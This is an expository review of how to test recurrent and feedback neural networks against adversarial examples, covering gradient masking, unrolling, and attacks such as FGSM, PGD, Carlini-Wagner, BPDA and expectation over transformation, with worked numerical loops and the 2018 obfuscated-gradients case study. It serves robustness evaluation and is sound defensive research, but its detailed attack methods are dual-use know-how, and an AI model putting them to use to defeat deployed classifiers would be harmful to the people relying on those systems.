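# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of recurrent and feedback neural networks

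## Recurrent networks, adversarial examples and what must be fixed before a test

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights repeatedly to a state that it carries forward, whereas a feedforward network passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network may run once for each step of a sequence, such as a word in a sentence or a frame in a video, or several times over one unchanging input, such as a photograph. Each pass is called an iteration. A feedback network is a recurrent network in which later layers send signals back to earlier ones.

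An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Several groups have reported that recurrent and feedback networks resist such inputs better than feedforward networks do. These reports are hard to check because the usual way to find an adversarial example is to follow a gradient, and repeated computation can make the gradient unreliable while leaving the model just as easy to fool. So before attacking a model, a tester needs to know what kind of loop it contains, what the attacker may do, and which of several possible outputs counts as the model's answer.

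### The families and their update rules

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, survey language models that run one block of layers several times, and they write the loop in a form that fits most of the other families too:

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t), \qquad \hat y = G(h_T)$$

Here $P$ turns the input $x$ into a first state, $F$ is the repeated part, and $G$ computes a prediction from the state after $T$ iterations. Many models also feed the input into every iteration, so the rule becomes $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)$, a small difference that matters a good deal to an attacker.

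Networks that read sequences receive a new piece of input at each step. The textbook rule is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, with the same matrices $W$ and $U$ at every step, and the length of the sequence sets the number of iterations. These networks differ from those that refine one input repeatedly. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) draws this distinction when it discusses a finding about a motion-estimation network that makes repeated passes over the same input. The paper does not apply the finding to its own model of the fly's visual system, because that model updates its state once per video frame.

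Feedback image networks belong to the repeated-pass kind. In CNN-F, which Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, introduced, a convolutional network first encodes the image into features $\hat h_0$ and predicts a label. A generative pathway then runs in the opposite direction and produces $g$, the features that the current prediction implies. The next iteration starts from a mixture of the two:

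$$\hat h_{t+1} = \hat h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - \hat h_t)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the generated features completely replace the old ones. Each iteration ends with a new prediction. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) send part of the state back through the whole network along with the image and give each successive contribution less weight. The simplest form of their rule is $h_{t+1} = h_t + e^{-t/\tau}\,\delta(x, h_t)$, where $\delta$ is the network's output. They set $\tau = 1$ and run five iterations, so the last contribution has a weight of $e^{-4}$, less than two per cent of the first contribution's weight.

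Deep equilibrium models take the loop to its limit. If the state settles as the iterations go on, it settles at a point $z^*$ with $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, and the model uses a numerical solver to find that point directly. The gradient comes from differentiating the equation itself, as Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, set out. In the usual notation:

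$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

with both derivatives taken at $z^*$. Nothing in this formula depends on the route by which the solver arrived. It is exact if the solver did arrive, and only then.

A neural differential equation replaces counted iterations with continuous time. Its state follows $dz/dt = f(z(t), t)$, starting from a value that the input determines. A computer still has to divide time into steps, and the simplest method, Euler's, gives $z_{n+1} = z_n + \Delta t\, f(z_n, t_n)$, which is a recurrent network. Adaptive solvers choose the size of each step as they go, so the number of steps can vary from input to input.

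Spiking networks imitate the pulses of nerve cells. A common rule for one unit is

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + w \cdot x_t - \vartheta s_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = 1 \text{ if } u_t \ge \vartheta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The charge $u$ leaks away at a rate set by $\beta$, builds up with input, and drops after a spike $s$. The threshold function that produces the spike has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the derivative does not exist. People who train these networks therefore use a surrogate gradient, which is the derivative of a smooth function with a similar shape. An attacker must also use a surrogate gradient, but can choose a different smooth function.

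### Unrolling a loop of three iterations

To get a gradient through a loop, one writes the loop out as an ordinary deep network whose layers happen to share weights. This is unrolling, and passing gradients back through the result is backpropagation through time. For three iterations on one input:

$$h_1 = F(h_0, x), \quad h_2 = F(h_1, x), \quad h_3 = F(h_2, x), \quad L = \ell(G(h_3), y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the right label $y$. Let $A_t$ be the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to the previous state, and $B_t$ its derivative with respect to $x$ with the previous state held fixed. The chain rule then gives

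$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_3}\left(B_3 + A_3 B_2 + A_3 A_2 B_1 + A_3 A_2 A_1 \frac{\partial h_0}{\partial x}\right)$$

Each place where the input enters contributes one term, which has a factor of $A$ for every iteration between that place and the output.

The recurrence $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x$, with $h_0 = 0$, illustrates the terms. Its first three states are $x$, $1.5x$ and $1.75x$, so the gradient of the third with respect to $x$ is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$. An end-to-end attack follows the final output back through every iteration and uses this full gradient. A first-pass attack follows only the first iteration's output and uses a gradient of 1. Both gradients have the same sign, so either attack would work here. If the factor is $-2$ instead of 0.5, the states become $x$, $-x$ and $3x$, and an attack on the second output pushes the input the wrong way for the third.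 In a network that reads a sequence, the input at each step has its own gradient. With a factor of 0.5 and three steps, the gradient is 1 for the last input and 0.25 for the first.

During backpropagation, each iteration of a network multiplies the gradient by a factor, so the gradient nearly vanishes when enough of these factors are below one. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) studied radio receivers with an iterative error-correcting decoder and found that each decoder iteration shrank the gradient by roughly one to two orders of magnitude. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not help an attacker find them.

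Reusing training code for an attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Backpropagation through time has to store every intermediate state, so developers often truncate it to save memory. Le and colleagues report that Huginn, a looped language model, passes gradients back through at most the last eight iterations during training. An attack that reuses such code also gets a truncated gradient. Huginn feeds the input into each iteration, so truncation would lose the earlier terms of the gradient and keep the later ones. In a model where the input enters only through $h_0$, the last term in the bracket is the only one, and truncation anywhere in the loop makes the gradient exactly zero. The attack then fails on every input, which looks like perfect robustness.

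### Why repetition looked like a defence

Yang and colleagues expect equilibrium models to be stable because, if a model's answer is an attractor (a point to which nearby states return), a small disturbance should die out. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) pursues a related idea by training differential-equation models so that neighbouring trajectories draw together. However, an attractor absorbs disturbances of the state, whereas an adversarial change to an image disturbs the input. In a model that reads the input at every iteration, that disturbance persists and moves the attractor. For example, the loop $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x$ halves any error in its state at each iteration, but it settles at $2x$, so it doubles any change in its input.

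Another hope is that an internal prediction can correct a corrupted input. In the theory of predictive coding, higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones, and the mismatch drives the next update. Huang and colleagues build on this theory, as do Calhas and Oliveira. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that people need recurrent feedback in the visual cortex to recognise difficult images. This evidence is suggestive, but most difficult images are not chosen by an adversary, and neither is the noise that Calhas and Oliveira test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it.

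### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

$x'$ is an adversarial example for an input $x$ with label $y$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most some $\epsilon$. The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so under a limit of 8/255 an attacker can change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and a limit on it allows a large change to a few coordinates or a small change to many. The two distances are not interchangeable. For example, a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard test set) has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

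The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

They reasoned that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. With thousands of inputs, imperceptible shifts add up. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, the method raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

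FGSM takes one large step and trusts the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker with access only to gradients would probably not do much better than PGD, and the field has largely used PGD as its benchmark since. But the evidence came from feedforward image classifiers, and restarts on a network that loops for fifty iterations may not reach such similar losses.

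Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the distance and raising the loss, their L2 attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model output a chosen wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

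where $Z$ are the logits, the class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The function $f$ falls to zero once class $t$ has the highest score, and a positive $\kappa$ demands a margin beyond that. A change of variables through the tanh function keeps pixel values in their legal range, and a search over $c$ balances the two terms. The choice of loss was no detail. With a loss built on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one. A search that starts from the clean image has almost nothing to follow. Logits avoid much of this, which is one reason to prefer them when the gradient must also survive a loop.

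### Threat models, and why the measured number is an upper bound

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make to an input, and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The permitted changes are usually defined by a distance measure and a maximum distance $\epsilon$ from the original input. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target model, because the attacker makes adversarial examples on another model and then tries them on the target. In the black-box setting, the attacker can also use gradient-free attacks, which rely only on the model's outputs.

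Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation as the default, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time, since a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This matters more for recurrent models because every gradient requires a pass through all the iterations, so a tester with a fixed amount of computing time is tempted to run fewer attack steps on them, even though they need more.

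Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly for *every* permitted change:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x':\, D(x_i, x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model outputs } y_i \text{ on } x']$$

No one can try every $x'$, so a tester runs attacks and counts the inputs that survive. Some of these may not be robust, because the attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to show only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does. When testers run several attacks, they should count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 5. Each alone gives 70%, but the model's robust accuracy is at most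 50%.

The upper bound that an attack places on robustness can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples against this defense for every image they tried. Only a proof can give a lower bound on robustness, and proofs remain much harder to obtain than attacks.

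### Settings that recurrence adds

The weights and the threat model mostly specify a robustness test of a feedforward classifier. Testing a recurrent model requires several further choices, and each choice produces a different classifier with its own robust accuracy.

The first setting to fix is the number of iterations at test time. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how Ouro, another looped language model, always runs four loops, while Huginn's user chooses the count at inference. The count affects accuracy even on ordinary inputs. Le and colleagues report that Huginn scores 58.54% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, at 8 iterations, 64.67% at 16 and 65.21% at 32. In LoopFormer, a third model, each update depends on how much of the iteration budget has been used, so a run of eight iterations differs from the first eight iterations of a run of sixteen.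 The counts used in training should also be recorded, because a model may behave quite differently at a count it never met in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) distinguishes models trained at one fixed count from those that draw a new count for each batch. If users can vary the count, a robustness claim has to hold at every value they can choose.

The evaluator must also specify which output counts as the model's prediction. CNN-F makes a prediction at every iteration and returns the last. Yang and colleagues consider three options for an equilibrium model: the final state, an early state, and the average of all states. The attacker's loss should use the same output as the model's prediction. If the model returns an average, an attack on the final state targets a different classifier from the one in use. Whether an earlier iteration offers a usable target depends on training. Ouro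 was trained with an output layer at the end of every loop, and all of these layers were trained. Huginn's training used only the final output, so its intermediate states had no explicit prediction to match.

In some models, the number of iterations, or depth, depends on the input. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026), a learned gate selects a separate depth for each token (a word or piece of a word). Huginn can stop when consecutive output distributions differ little, and adaptive solvers for differential equations use tolerances in a similar way. A changed input can therefore change the number of iterations, and with it the answer. A gradient computed at a fixed depth does not account for that jump. An attacker may still use such gradients, or any other shortcut, provided that the final check of success runs the deployed model with its real stopping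 rule. Testers should also check the stopping rule in the code rather than rely on its description. In the released version of Ouro that Le and colleagues discuss, the exit threshold determines which output the model returns, but the remaining iterations still run.

The initial state $h_0$ may be zero, a function of the input, or random. If it depends on the input, the gradient includes a term in $\partial h_0/\partial x$, and omitting it weakens the attack. For a model that processes a stream, the tester has to specify whether the state resets between inputs. If it does not, an attacker who controlled the previous input has already influenced the initial state for the current one.

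A random initial state, as in Calhas and Oliveira's models, means that the same image can get different answers on different runs. Athalye and colleagues make the standard assumption that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draw. The tester must then define what counts as a successful attack. Counting an input as broken after one wrong answer favours the attacker. For some defences, Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter rule that counts an input as broken only if all ten runs are wrong. Either rule is defensible if the tester reports it.

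### Whether the attacker sees the intermediate states

Standard attack software computes the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input. When applied to an equilibrium model, it ignores the intermediate states along the solver's path, so Yang and colleagues describe the result as a grey-box test, between white-box and black-box. A defender can benefit from this, deliberately or accidentally, by taking the prediction from an early or averaged state while the attack targets the final one.

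Keeping the intermediate states secret is a poor foundation for a claim of robustness. The states are a function of the input, the weights and the initial state, so anyone who has the weights can compute them by running the network. If the initial state is random, the attacker can sample it and do the same. A threat model that gives the attacker the weights but not the states therefore withholds something the attacker can compute. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Cryptographic keys and randomness drawn fresh for each run meet these conditions, but intermediate states do not, since the only way to replace them is to change the model.

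More basically, robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful $x'$ exists within $\epsilon$, regardless of what an attacker can see. Hiding the states doesn't remove any such $x'$; it only makes them harder to find by one method. A company that serves a model over the internet may keep both weights and states private, and can reasonably ask how robust the model is to outsiders. The answer is a black-box result, which should be tested with transferred and gradient-free attacks and reported as black-box robustness. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

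## Obfuscated gradients and how repeated computation produces them

Under gradient masking, an attacker can have every weight and intermediate state of a network and still lack a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that necessarily follows from a defence's design. In other networks, masking arises during training, for instance when the weights converge to values whose gradients point the wrong way.

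Recurrent networks don't fit neatly into either description. The loop is part of the design, but whether it spoils the gradient depends on the weights, which training determines. An architecture diagram alone therefore can't show whether a recurrent model masks its gradients.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A loop can produce any of these, and sometimes several at once.

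A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is incorrect. The usual cause is a hard decision, such as a gate that either passes a signal or blocks it. The derivative of such a gate, which CNN-F contains, is zero wherever it is defined. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that rounding has the same effect in quantized networks, which store their values at only a few levels. If every path from input to output runs through such an operation, the gradient is exactly zero.

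Numerical solvers distort gradients more subtly. The gradient formula for equilibrium models is inexact when the solver stops before reaching the solution, and an adaptive solver's output can jump when its number of steps changes. Ordinary coding errors can also produce wrong gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work that found incorrect gradients in diffusion purification, a defence that cleans an image through many rounds of denoising before classifying it.

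A fully differentiable computation can also have a shattered gradient if following the gradient does not raise the loss over any useful distance. One detector that Athalye and colleagues examined measured an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. The gradient gave a direction relative to the current neighbours, but the neighbours changed as the input moved.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. A recurrent network may start from a random state or add fresh noise at every iteration, so a gradient from one run applies only to that run. Recurrence can make this problem worse than in a feedforward network, because a small random difference in the initial state may determine where the state settles.

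Vanishing and exploding gradients are the kind of obfuscated gradient most closely tied to recurrence. Athalye and colleagues trace them to defences that evaluate a network several times and feed each output back in as the next input. Such a defence is an extremely deep network when unrolled.

### The gradient as a product

Suppose first that the input enters the loop only through the initial state. With $A_t$ as before for the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, the gradient through $T$ iterations is

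$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\; A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_2 A_1 \; \frac{\partial h_0}{\partial x}$$

Each $A_t$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every component of the new state with respect to every component of the old one. If no Jacobian can stretch a vector by more than a factor $\rho$, the product of all $T$ Jacobians can't stretch it by more than $\rho^T$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $T = 20$, this bound is about one millionth.

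Early work on recurrent networks did not treat this as an obstacle. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) noted that the fast gradient sign method still applies to a network with recurrent connections as long as the model is differentiable. That is correct, but a derivative can exist and still be useless to an attacker. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, encountered this problem when they attacked a network that judges a speaker's emotion, sex or identity from raw sound. Each recording had 96,000 samples, and the derivatives for roughly the first 60,000 were close to zero, even though the network used LSTM layers, a recurrent design with gates that help it retain information.

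Gong and Poellabauer then built a feedforward substitute, used it to make adversarial examples, and tested them on the recurrent network. The recurrent network's error rate in telling sad speech from angry speech rose from 16% to 48%, which is close to guessing. The recurrent network was therefore fragile, even though its own gradient had carried little information about most of the recording.

They overstate the problem when they call vanishing gradients inherent to recurrent networks. Their derivation bounds each Jacobian by the slope of tanh, which never exceeds one, but the Jacobian of $\tanh(Ux_t + Ws_{t-1})$ also contains the matrix $W$. Large weights can make the norms of these Jacobians exceed one, and their product may then grow.

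### Two loops with small gradients

A loop with a single number as its state is enough to show why the size of the gradient is a poor guide. Take

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.1$$

and compare it with $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t$ from the same start. The derivative of the first loop is a product of the factors $3(1 - h_t^2)$, one for each new state. The derivative of the second is $0.5^T$.

| Iterations | Output of the tanh loop | Its derivative with respect to the input | Output of the halving loop | Its derivative with respect to the input |
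|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.291 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 4.2 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.71 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0031 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The tanh loop pushes its state away from zero and towards one of two resting points, near 0.995 and −0.995. Its derivative grows for two iterations while the state is still moving, then shrinks towards zero once the state has settled. Changing the input to −0.1 changes the output to −0.995, even though the derivative after ten iterations is small enough to suggest that the input hardly matters. Nearly all of the change in output happens in a tiny interval around zero, where the derivative after ten iterations reaches $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The loop's gradient therefore explodes near zero and vanishes at inputs farther away.

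In the halving loop, the output really is insensitive to its input. Moving the input from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the output after ten iterations by only 0.0002. The tanh loop after five iterations has almost the same derivative at its starting input, about 0.001, but the same move changes its output by 1.99.

A small gradient alone therefore can't distinguish masking from robustness, because it describes one point and robustness concerns every input within $\epsilon$. The halving loop is insensitive because its derivative is small everywhere, which an attacker can't tell from the gradient at one input. Even an insensitive output does not guarantee a robust classifier. If the label changes only when the output moves by 0.01, no input between −0.1 and 0.1 can change it. But if the label is the sign of the output, an input of −0.1 changes the halving loop's label too.

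Exploding gradients instead mislead because they are accurate over too short a distance. The loop $h_{t+1} = 4h_t(1-h_t)$ keeps numbers between 0 and 1 in that range, and after ten iterations its output rises and falls 512 times as the input goes from 0 to 1. On average, the gradient keeps the same sign over less than a thousandth of the range. An attack step of 0.01 crosses about ten such stretches, so the gradient at the start of the step is a poor guide to the output at the end.

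### When the sign of the gradient is enough

FGSM and the usual L-infinity form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they still work when the gradient shrinks but keeps its sign. In the tanh loop, the derivative is still positive after ten iterations, so a sign-based attack lowers the output by reducing the input. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, one step moves the input from 0.1 to −0.05, and the output flips. An attack whose step is proportional to the gradient would barely move the input.

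Attacks that rescale the gradient in other ways are also partly protected, but their code needs checking. The Adam optimizer, for example, divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. A gradient of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ is much smaller than the constant, so the step is about 500 times too short.

Underflow removes the protection because computers cannot represent arbitrarily small numbers. The tanh loop's derivative becomes exactly zero at about the 33rd iteration in single precision, and at about the eighth in half precision, which saves memory. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stops. Something similar may explain the speech result. Gong and Poellabauer used a sign attack, which smaller derivatives alone should not have hurt, yet it meaningfully perturbed only the end of the recording. The derivatives for earlier parts had probably reached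 zero or been lost to rounding error.

A saturated loss can remove the gradient before it reaches the loop. With two classes and a cross-entropy loss, the backward pass starts with the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class leads by 20 logits, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Code that computes $1-p$ in single precision returns exactly zero once the lead passes about 17. Carlini and Wagner's logit loss avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the gradient shrinks inside the loop.

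With many inputs, the loop rarely shrinks every direction equally. If it multiplies one direction of the state by 0.9 at each iteration and another by 0.5, then after ten iterations it has scaled the first component of the gradient by about 360 times as much as the second. Gradients for different target classes then tend to lie along nearly the same line, and their signs may depend more on the loop than on the attacker's goal.

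### Feeding the input in again

Many recurrent models read the input at every iteration, which makes the gradient a sum of terms instead of a single product, as in the unrolled loop of three iterations. The term for the last iteration, $B_T$, contains no Jacobian of the loop, so repetition cannot shrink it. In $h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t + x)$, with $h_0 = 0$ and $x = 0.1$, the derivative settles near 0.0085 however long the loop runs. This makes underflow less likely, but the gradient is still not trustworthy, because the late terms describe how the input shifts the resting point that the state has already settled near. The early terms, which contain the information about how to reach the other resting point, still vanish.

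The two effects can point in opposite directions. Consider

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t - x), \qquad h_0 = x = 0.1$$

The output settles near 0.994. From the fifth iteration onwards, the derivative is negative, ending at about −0.013. An attacker who follows this gradient to lower the output will increase $x$. But an input of −0.1 gives −0.994, so the attacker needed to decrease $x$. The gradient is exact, large enough to compute, and passes through every iteration, yet a sign attack that uses it moves $x$ away from the adversarial example. The derivative of the first iteration's output is about 1.9, which has the correct sign. An end-to-end attack is the natural starting point for a recurrent model, but it is not always the strongest attack.

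### The nine defences of 2018

The ideas above became standard after a case study of papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

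| Defence | Method | Type of obfuscation | Data and limit | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet, normalized L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
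| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches units off at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a close match from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, normalized L2 0.005 | 55% |

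The count of seven slightly overstates the attackers' success, because local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. The claims of the other two papers held up. Both used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN matter most for recurrent networks because both run a long loop before they classify. The PixelDefend paper dismisses an attack through the unrolled loop, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. The Defense-GAN paper does unroll its loop, but its attack fooled the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much the image could change. An attacker with no limit can replace the image entirely, so the low success rate reflects a failure of the attack rather than the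 strength of the defense.

### Approximating the backward pass

The remedy for a shattered gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real model forwards and replaces the unhelpful part with a smooth stand-in when passing gradients back. In the simplest case, a defence cleans the input with some function $p$ and passes the result to an ordinary classifier $C$. If cleaning changes the image only slightly, then $p(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $p$ as one:

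$$\nabla_x C(p(x)) \approx \nabla_u C(u)\,\Big|_{u = p(x)}$$

More generally, a hard function $s$ inside a loop needs a smooth function $\tilde s$ of similar shape. For an iteration $h_{t+1} = F(s(h_t), x)$, the backward pass uses

$$A_{t+1} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\; \tilde s\,'(h_t)$$

where every $h_t$ comes from the real forward pass. That last condition matters. When Athalye and colleagues put the smooth version into the forward pass as well, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding became many times weaker.

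Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 against a special attack that its designers had built. An attack that used a stand-in, replacing the encoding's jumps with ramps on the backward pass, cut accuracy to 1% at half that limit. For PixelDefend, the stand-in covered the entire cleaning loop, and accuracy fell to 9% from the 46% that its designers had reported.

A stand-in for a whole loop has to approximate the whole loop well, though, which gets harder as the loop gets longer. A 10% error in each of ten factors can compound to a factor of 2.6, and errors in direction can compound too. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports a case where BPDA was the weak attack. The defence cleans an image by taking 1,500 small random steps guided by a learned energy function, which gives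 low values to likely images. Its designers had reported 54.9% robust accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues measured 49.8% with the same kind of attack on a version with smooth activations, and 6.08% when they followed the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps.

The exact gradient was usable despite the length of the loop, probably because each step changes the image only a little. Apart from the noise, the rule is $x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)$, so each step's Jacobian is the identity minus a small correction, and a product of such matrices need not shrink quickly. Looped networks that add a small update to their state at each iteration have the same structure.

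Earlier testers had approximated the gradient because computing it exactly took too much memory. Du and colleagues instead used gradient checkpointing. They ran the loop forwards, saving only the states and the random draws, then worked backwards, recomputing one iteration at a time and multiplying its derivative into the running product. This kept GPU memory use constant and roughly doubled the running time, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. With the resulting gradient, they measured 42.75% accuracy for a diffusion-based defence, whose designers had reported 70.64% using an approximate gradient. For a differentiable recurrent network, memory use and running time are therefore weak reasons to truncate the gradient, and BPDA is best kept for operations that have no useful derivative.

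### Averaging over randomness

For stochastic gradients, the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker targets the model's average behaviour over its randomness $\xi$, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(x, \xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x L(x, \xi)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x, \xi_i)$$

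In a recurrent model, $\xi$ includes the random initial state and any noise inside the loop, and the attacker draws fresh samples of it at every attack step. Athalye and colleagues successfully attacked stochastic activation pruning with ten samples per step. The designers of random resizing had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EOT reduced this accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

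Averaging over a few random runs does not help when the gradient vanishes in almost every run. Suppose the tanh loop starts from its input of 0.1 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average output after ten iterations has a derivative of about 4.8 with respect to the input, but nearly all of that comes from roughly one draw in 4,500, where the starting state falls almost exactly on zero. An attacker who averages ten or twenty draws will usually get a gradient close to zero. This estimate is useless even though the formula is correct, so a tester should increase the number of draws, $k$, and check whether the result changes.

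Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is if a single wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Du and colleagues reclassified adversarial examples from an earlier attack on a diffusion defence, using 50 random runs for each example instead of one. They measured 61.57% robust accuracy, whereas the earlier attack's developers had reported 46.88%.

### Changing the variable of the search

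Reparameterization avoids the loop's gradient altogether. Take a loop $p$ that cleans an image before a classifier $C$ sees it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $r$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that

$$x = r(z), \qquad p(r(z)) = r(z) \text{ for all } z$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ and needs only the gradient of $C(r(z))$, which does not pass through the loop. Defense-GAN suggests an obvious choice of $r$, because its loop searches for the generator's closest match to the input. An image that the generator made should already be its own closest match. Athalye and colleagues therefore minimized

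$$\|r(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(r(z))$$

where $r$ is the generator and $\ell$ falls as the classifier's answer becomes wrong. This found an adversarial example for every image, with an average distortion only 1.46 times what the undefended classifier needed.

These examples failed against the real Defense-GAN because its imperfect search for the closest match moved the adversarial images away from where the attacker had put them. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA to attack the real system and succeeded on 45% of images, which gives the 55% in the table. The real defence kept some robustness only because its search was imperfect, since an ideal version would have had none.

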